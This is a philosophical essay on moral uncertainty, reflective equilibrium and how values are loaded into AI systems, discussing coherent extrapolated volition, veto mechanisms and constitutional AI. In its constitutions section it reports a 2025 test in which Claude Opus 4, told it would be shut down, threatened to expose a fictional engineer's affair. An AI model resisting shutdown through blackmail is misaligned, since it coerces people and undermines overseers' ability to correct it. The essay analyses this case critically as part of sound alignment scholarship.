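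1. The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness implies that the farmer may not spray.
2. That is unacceptable.
3. So the rule is false.

This is the three-line test applied to a rule for choosing between moral theories, rather than to a moral theory. The evaluator again supplies the second line. Someone who is very worried about moral catastrophes may think the farmer ought to hold back, and may keep the rule and accept its verdict. An evaluator who wanted to avoid relying on contested verdicts now has to rely on one to judge the rule.

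If she is unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or follow the most probable theory, she could apply the method again by assigning probabilities to these two rules. But then she needs another rule to combine them, and she may be unsure about that one too. If she had to justify each rule by a higher one before using it, she would never get to the case of the farmer's field.

A defender of the test can reply that the evaluator does not have to do this. Ruth gave up her first principle about promises because it implied that the widow must stay in her house, and she did not need a theory about principles to notice the conflict. The evaluator can likewise count her judgement about the farmer against the rule. She did not derive the judgement from the rule, so it meets the requirement of principle-independence. She can revise either one, and this ordinary revision can stop when her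 rule and her judgements agree. The regress would be vicious only if no judgement could count as evidence until a higher rule supported it, and Alston's argument about perception gives some reason to reject that requirement.

This answers the regress well, but it doesn't answer Brandt's objection. The judgement about the farmer must have some initial credibility to support a conclusion, and people have less experience judging rules for moral uncertainty than judging promises.

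The farmer's values also affect the probabilities she assigns. She arrives at a 0.1% probability for a theory about insects by considering arguments and how well the theory fits her other moral judgements, since no survey or experiment can establish the figure. When she sees what the rule implies, she may want to reduce it to one in a billion. That would be reasonable if the case had shown her something new about the theory. But if she gave the theory only 0.1% because she was already sure that farmers may spray their fields, lowering the figure further for that reason would count the same judgement twice.

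The two evaluators will therefore assign different probabilities to utilitarianism in the bridge case. If one is 90% confident in it and the other 10%, and both use −10 for the infringement, pushing the man has an expected value of 2.6 for the first and −8.6 for the second, so they still disagree about what to do. As peers, they might average their probabilities to 50%, which gives −3 and favors not pushing. But the first evaluator may think that −10 greatly exaggerates how bad it is to infringe a right and propose −1, which gives 1.5 and favors pushing. They would then have to agree how many lives a right is worth, and if they could do that, they probably would not have disagreed about the push.

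## Value loading and the choice of values for an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. People can usually go on disagreeing about moral questions, such as how many lives a right is worth, but the makers of an artificial agent have less freedom to do so, because the agent will act on some values whether or not they have settled which ones are correct. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the task of giving an agent the values its makers intend the value-loading problem. He was chiefly worried about agents far more capable than people, because their makers might not get a second chance to load the values they intended.

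Part of the problem is technical, because an artificial agent's makers may know what they want but fail to convey it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) imagines makers who train a system to make people smile and get one that fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He thought that makers who overcame every technical difficulty could still fail just as badly by choosing the wrong values.

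### Why a list of values seems bound to fail

Suppose the makers decide to load a moral theory. They reject act utilitarianism because the agent would push the man off the footbridge. They turn to a theory on which nobody may ever infringe a right, but find that the agent would let a street burn rather than break a lock to reach the water. Then they try the rule that the agent must protect everyone from harm, and realise that it might forbid people to climb mountains or leave home. Each time, they have run the three-line test and supplied the second line from their own values, so a team of committed utilitarians would have accepted the first theory.

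Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect any short list to fail. First, people care about far more than a short list can hold. If human motivation has 245 components (his illustrative number) and the makers convey ten of them perfectly, the agent will disregard the other 235. It may then keep people safe at the expense of their liberty. Second, a moral rule makes sense only to someone who shares the emotions people take for granted in each other, and a machine would not share them.

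The point about shared emotions has lost some force since 2004. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of human writing. They can often predict how people would interpret a moral rule, though they will not necessarily act on that interpretation.

Even a complete list of values, perfectly understood, could be wrong. Many educated people in 1800 accepted slavery, and an agent that permanently enforced their values might have protected it. Yudkowsky thinks some practice that we consider normal may one day look just as bad. He complained that people who proposed principles for AI never allowed for the possibility that they had chosen the wrong ones.

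The makers could hedge by giving the agent several moral theories and having it maximise expected choiceworthiness. They would then have to choose the theories, their probabilities and a common scale for comparing them.

Bostrom discussed another approach, called indirect normativity, in which the makers specify a way of finding the right values and leave the agent to carry it out. For example, they might tell it to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. There may be nothing for it to discover if moral realism is false, and even if realism is true, the agent still needs a method of discovery. If that method starts from human moral judgements, as reflective equilibrium does, the makers will have to specify whose judgements to use and how to correct them.

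### What goes in and what comes out

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is the best-known indirect approach. He introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred the empty box A would not really help him. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition.

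The proposal extends this idea to everyone, and to the much harder question of what a powerful AI should do. In outline, the system would:

1. Model the minds of living people in as much detail as it needs.
2. Predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.
3. Look for wishes on which these predicted people agree.
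4. Let those wishes determine what happens next, including whether to keep the procedure.

More knowledge corrects mistakes like Fred's about the boxes, and faster thinking helps people find better means to their ends. Becoming more like the people they wish they were can also change their ends. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but claims the reason is that Steve hurts others. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The phrase about growing up together means that the system should also predict how people would influence each other.

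The third step weighs how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a mild and confused preference shared by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one shared by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to be more willing to hold back because of a strange wish than to act on one. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp, the system should stop people destroying cheesecakes but should not fill anyone's life with them.

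He changed his mind about these rules while writing. If the system began with a rule that required compromise, people might have to compromise even on whether to drop that rule. He therefore moved the rules into his description of a pleasant world to live in and kept the starting procedure as open as possible. People might want it to produce a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. The system would shut down if they wanted nothing, or if their wishes did not agree enough to act on. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, that human values may not converge and that such a system would be difficult to build.

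Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect agreement. People often disagree because they have their facts wrong, reason badly or act on impulses they would rather not have, and his second step would correct these. He also suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a conflict hates the other, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone reinforce one another.

This is plausible for many political quarrels but less so for the footbridge case. The two evaluators already agree on the facts, and neither wants to be someone who judges the push differently. Their disagreement could survive the procedure, much as simulated agents with different starting points usually reached different equilibria.

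### Choices the designers cannot hand over

The procedure's designers must make some choices themselves, starting with whose minds to include. Yudkowsky includes the people now alive. Animals and future generations count only if living people, once extrapolated, would want them to. He says, for example, that humanity could decide to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. But someone who thinks a chimpanzee's suffering matters in its own right will object to letting humans decide whether it counts.

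The designers also have to decide whether to combine people's wishes or serve each person's separately. A system that served each person separately would avoid the tyranny of the majority. Yudkowsky objects that a baby has no wish to become an adult, so a system that extrapolated the baby's mind alone might turn it into something no parent would recognise. He also argues that people can vote to switch from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not the reverse. This gives a designer who wants to keep options open a good reason to start with a collective procedure. A libertarian who thinks that no majority may coerce an individual will reply that the designers had no right to start with one.

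Yudkowsky himself raises the most troubling case. Suppose that 80% of people, even after extrapolation, would let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. The other 20% are horrified but are overruled. The designers could prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the procedure. Yudkowsky refuses because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He adds that a machine can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them.

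Yudkowsky's explanation of where the machine would get the idea of a right seems correct, but it leaves open how much weight to give the people who believe in one. A critic can say that the procedure might permit torture, that this is unacceptable, and that the procedure is therefore wrong. This argument applies the three-line test to a method for choosing values. Yudkowsky accepts that the procedure might permit torture, though he would let somebody switch the system off.

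Yudkowsky defends his choices with a thought experiment about terrorists who are writing a powerful AI and sincerely fear they may be making a moral mistake. Advising them to adopt our values is useless, since they would advise us to adopt theirs. Any advice that both sides could accept has to be more general, for example that an AI's makers should not trust their present selves and should include everybody. He thinks he should follow the advice he would give the terrorists.

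The argument gives an AI's makers a strong reason not to load their own opinions into it. But it works only for people who already accept that they could be badly wrong and that they should follow the rules they recommend to others. Yudkowsky stipulates that his terrorists accept both. A believer who is certain of a revelation would advise everyone to follow it. Yudkowsky does not claim that his argument avoids relying on such prior commitments, and he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

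### Which idealisation?

The four changes in the second step are vague, and making them precise in different ways could give different results. Philosophers who discuss idealised values have looked for a single correct version. There seem to be three possible sources for one, and each has problems.

The designers might look for a standard that doesn't depend on what the person herself thinks of it, such as full information. Suppose Ruth, the retired teacher, could spend a year in a monastery. She would come to believe that attachment to particular people is a mistake, and would say that the year had opened her eyes. If she instead spent the year caring for her grandchildren, she would conclude that such attachments matter more than anything, and would again say that her eyes had been opened. She would not acquire a false belief in either case. An idealised Ruth with full information would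 have to know what both lives are like, but her values might depend on which she experienced first. Full information also would not determine how much weight she should give simplicity when she compares moral principles.

The designers might instead let Ruth choose the procedure. But she may have no settled view about monasteries, and they wanted to idealise her partly to resolve such conflicts. Even if she has a view, it would become the one opinion of hers that nothing could correct. She may prefer a procedure that never exposes her to doubt, and we would like to say that this is a mistake.

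Choosing the procedure that an idealised Ruth would choose is circular, because we would already need a procedure for idealising her. We could instead require only that she would approve of the procedure after going through it, but both the monastery and the grandchildren pass that test, and brainwashing might too.

It is also unclear whether even one person's judgements would ever settle. Ruth might reach different final views depending on the order in which she heard the arguments, or she might keep changing her mind for ever. Rawls could accept this because he thought a new case might upset an equilibrium, but the designers of an irreversible system need something more permanent.

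In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that values depend on people's attitudes should want to idealise those attitudes. We have a reason to change the battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be right. A realist can similarly hope that better conditions will bring Ruth closer to the truth. A constructivist cannot give that reason, but can answer that Fred himself wants the diamond and not box A, so Fred's own aims justify the correction. That answer works well for Fred's choice of box but less well for Ruth, because the year in the monastery changes her aims.

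The best reply to these worries is that the designers may not need a unique answer. Almost every version of Ruth we would consider wiser than her would oppose slavery and poisoned rivers, whatever they thought about monasteries. A system could act where these versions all agree and otherwise leave people alone. We would still have to decide which versions to consult, but if the agreement is wide enough, the result will not depend much on exactly which ones we choose.

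Yudkowsky also accepts that different starting procedures may lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and does not mind as long as we end up somewhere good to live. This is reasonable, but someone still has to judge whether the outcome is good to live in.

### The veto

The makers could look at the outcome before they let the system act on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, somebody tolerant and broad-minded who would see what the system predicts and answer only yes or no. The proposal leads to a dilemma:

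1. If the judge may veto the outcome, present values decide whether the wiser values are acceptable.
2. If nobody may veto it, everyone has to trust a procedure that people chose by their present values.

To show the danger of a veto, Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether to abolish slavery if it led to this. He thinks any future better than ours will certainly contain something that horrifies us. But without a veto, nobody would notice if the extrapolation went wrong and produced something that really was horrifying.

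An example with invented figures shows how a veto can reduce the risk of a bad outcome. Suppose the procedure has an 80% chance of producing a good outcome and a 20% chance of producing a bad one. The judge is easily shocked, so she approves only half of the good outcomes, but she approves only a tenth of the bad ones. She then approves 42% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1), and an approved outcome has only about a 5% chance of being bad, compared with 20% without her veto. However, there is a 40% chance that the procedure produces a good outcome and she rejects it. If she were as likely to approve a bad outcome as a good one, the chance that an approved outcome is bad would stay at 20%.

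A veto can be useful even when present values are quite unreliable, provided people who judge by them are more likely to reject bad outcomes than good ones. Whether they are is the same question a critic like Brandt raises about moral judgements in general. Whether the protection is worth its drawbacks depends on what happens after a refusal. Yudkowsky says a refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before, as long as the system has not acted. He would therefore let people stop the system but not direct it.

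A judge who can use an off switch repeatedly can influence which outcome occurs, as well as prevent bad ones. Suppose one procedure in ten would produce the future she favours. If she may reject outcomes until she likes one, and the makers write a new procedure each time, she has a 27% chance of seeing her favourite within three attempts and an 81% chance within sixteen. Yudkowsky calls this gerrymandering. He would allow about three attempts, but thinks the makers should rethink their whole strategy as soon as the first one fails, and he calls anyone who needs more than three incompetent.

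Proceeding in small steps is a gentler way to reduce the risks. People could first deal with urgent dangers and give themselves more time to think, then let their slightly wiser selves decide on the next change. At every stage, the judges would understand what they were judging, so they would be less likely to reject it merely because it was strange. This seems better than a single leap. Still, many small steps can take people a long way, and people will often be glad of each step they have taken, as Ruth would be after either of her two years.

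The dilemma shows that indirect approaches depend on present values, as does any list of values, but not that they are worthless. An indirect approach uses present values to choose a procedure that may then correct some of them. Someone in 1800 who accepted slavery, for example, might still have agreed that people should listen to everyone affected before deciding. But this advantage depends on people judging procedures better than they judge the questions those procedures are meant to settle.

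### Constitutions for language models

Companies that train language models use more modest methods. They first train a model to predict text from the internet and books, then train it on examples of good answers and often on people's rankings of its answers. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developers also write a set of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and further training favours the answers that a model judges to fit them best.

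Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that this process resembles wide reflective equilibrium, and matches their parts roughly as follows:

| Wide reflective equilibrium | Counterpart in training, according to Brophy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered judgements | The mass of text the model first learns from |
| Considered judgements | Selected example answers and people's rankings |
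| Moral principles | Constitutional principles, and regularities in the trained model's behaviour |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and science, and also the constitution |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of criticism, revision and training |

A lot of selection takes place before a model has any principles. Its makers have to decide which of the internet's moral opinions to discard, just as Ruth had to decide whether to trust a judgement she made in grief.

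But the constitution appears in two rows of the table, and Daniels's independence constraint requires background theories to have some support of their own. If the same document supplies both the principles and the theory used to check them, their agreement supports neither. Brophy acknowledges a related difference, that the model receives the constitution as instructions from its designers and not as an independently supported theory.

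Brophy identifies other limits. In constitutional AI as he describes it, the principles may be fixed, so that a conflict changes the model's answers but never the principles. The designers do any reflecting. They usually aim for safe and acceptable behaviour, whereas someone who seeks reflective equilibrium wants justified beliefs. Brophy also holds that models have no beliefs or commitments of their own, so their "judgements" are only outputs.

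To bring training closer to the ideal, he suggests that humans supervise a review of the constitution when conflicts persist. A program would compare the model's judgements with its principles and with various ethical theories, and score how badly they fit. He also wants the public to help write constitutions, perhaps several of them for people with different outlooks.

Brophy argues for these changes by citing a test from 2025. In a simulation, Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4 that it was about to be shut down, and in some runs the model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair. Brophy sees this as a lack of equilibrium between the model's principles and its judgements under pressure.

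A coherence score could detect such a conflict, but a model whose principles and judgements were bad in the same way would still score well, for example if it approved of blackmail in principle and practised it. Brophy thinks that reflective equilibrium is a good process and can therefore give training some of its own justification. That is too optimistic, because a good process can preserve a terrible starting point, as it does for the man who believes in a duty to kill at random. Brophy's proposal to include more people addresses this problem better than the score does.

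Brophy was writing before Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for the model, and plays a crucial role in training. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the document to create training data and to rank responses, and has kept some absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic says in its announcement that explaining its reasons should make training more likely to produce good values, but warns that the model may not always live up to them.

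The new document shows that the makers revise their principles between versions, which partly answers Brophy's complaint but not his point about who does the reflecting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that the document gives final authority to Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes". The company therefore has a veto, and more control than Yudkowsky would have given his Last Judge, because it can rewrite the document and train another model as often as it likes. This lets it correct mistakes, which is valuable while nobody knows how to load values reliably, but it also lets the company keep revising until the model's verdicts suit the people in charge.

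### When a model endorses its values

Suppose the makers of a trained model ask it to reflect on its constitution, and it writes that it has considered the objections and endorses the constitution's values. The makers might take this as a sign that they chose those values well.

When a model endorses the document that sets out its values, evaluators should first ask whether it would have done the same if the values had been bad. The model learned from the document, and training rewarded responses that fitted it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its core values in late 2025, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the description had been part of its training. A model trained equally hard on a worse document might endorse that one just as warmly. Its endorsement would then be circular, like a utilitarian's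 praise for his theory because it agrees with verdicts he derived from it.

A hypothetical example shows how little such an endorsement adds. Suppose the makers are 70% confident that their document is broadly right, and the model has a 98% chance of endorsing it if it is right and a 94% chance if it is wrong. An endorsement should raise their confidence only to 71%. A rejection should lower it to 44%, because the model is three times as likely to reject the document if it is wrong than if it is right.

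A model's rejection of the values it was trained to hold is much better evidence about them than its endorsement would be, as when a supporter of total utilitarianism recoils from the Repugnant Conclusion. But the rejection may have another cause, such as training that failed to convey the values, so the makers would have to look at the model's reasons. If the model gives an argument they had overlooked, they can assess it for themselves, and it is better evidence than the disagreement alone.

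Parents also train their children, and we do not dismiss every adult's values for that reason. But most adults have also met people their parents did not choose, and some have rejected what they learned at home, so their agreement with their parents could have turned out otherwise. Makers could partly imitate this by asking models that never trained on the document to judge its verdicts without seeing the principles. This would meet the requirement of principle-independence, but it would not remove shared sources, because those models and the document's authors have learned from much of the same human writing. The constitution's listed authors even include several Claude models, so a later model's agreement may partly be agreement with its predecessors.

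If Street's constructivism is true and a model has a point of view, its endorsement of its values after reflection might help determine what it has reason to do. Brophy would deny that a model has a point of view, whereas Nolan reports that Anthropic considers it possible that Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. Either way, the people who have to live with the model would learn little from its endorsement, since the ideally coherent Caligula endorses his values too.

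### Who grades the answers

Developers also evaluate a model by grading its answers to moral questions. Brophy discusses a version of the moral Turing test in which human judges compare a model's moral judgements with a person's and say which they prefer. He objects that a model could pass by imitation and asks whose morality the judges should represent, since even experts disagree.

A model's score on a moral test can depend heavily on who the graders are. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model's score on each is the share of graders who agree with its answer. On 60 questions, two models both give answers that everyone accepts. The other 40 are about killing one person to save several. Model A always opposes the killing, and model B always approves of it.

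| Graders (invented figures) | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% think the killing is wrong | 90 | 70 |
| 25% think the killing is wrong | 70 | 90 |
| Any graders, with the 40 disputed questions removed | 100 | 100 |

The models' answers are the same in every row. If the testers keep the disputed questions, the graders' values determine which model scores highest. If they drop those questions, as Tersman's filter would suggest, the test no longer distinguishes between the models.

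Real graders may also be inconsistent. The academics in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, on average, rated throwing the switch mildly good if they read that case first and mildly bad if they read it second. If a tester used these averages as the correct answers, whether a model was marked right for calling the act mildly good would depend on the order in which the academics had read the cases. Graders like the liberal students in Uhlmann and colleagues' experiments might also judge an answer that sacrifices Tyrone more harshly than one that sacrifices Chip.

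Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that a model that learns to please a group of raters is aligned with the rating procedure, which may or may not favour justice. If most people in a society supported a discriminatory policy, a model that refused to endorse it would lose marks. Neuman adds that anyone who calls a model biased needs a standard to measure the bias against, such as equal treatment, need or compensation for past wrongs, and that these standards conflict.

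A model could do the grading instead, which would cost less and might make the scores more consistent. But a grader trained on the same constitution as the model it grades will tend to give higher scores to answers that fit that constitution. Brophy notes that a separate critic may also apply the principles differently from the model it judges, so a score can depend on how the critic interprets them.

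Neuman is more hopeful about models as moral judges. Rawls's original position requires people to set aside their own identity, which nobody can fully do. A language model has no class, race or childhood to set aside, and it has learned from the writing of people with many different identities. Neuman suggests that it might approach impartiality by combining their standpoints into a "view from everywhere". He warns that it might equally well average the opinions in its training text or repeat phrases that its makers rewarded. Some people have written far more than others, so averaging the texts would give their opinions more weight.

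Testers can at least make the dependence visible. They could report separate scores from graders with different moral views, so readers can see which results hold for all of them. They could also swap the names or groups in a question, leave everything else the same and see whether the model's answer changes. The second check assumes a moral claim, that names should make no difference, but almost all of the students in Uhlmann's studies would have accepted it.
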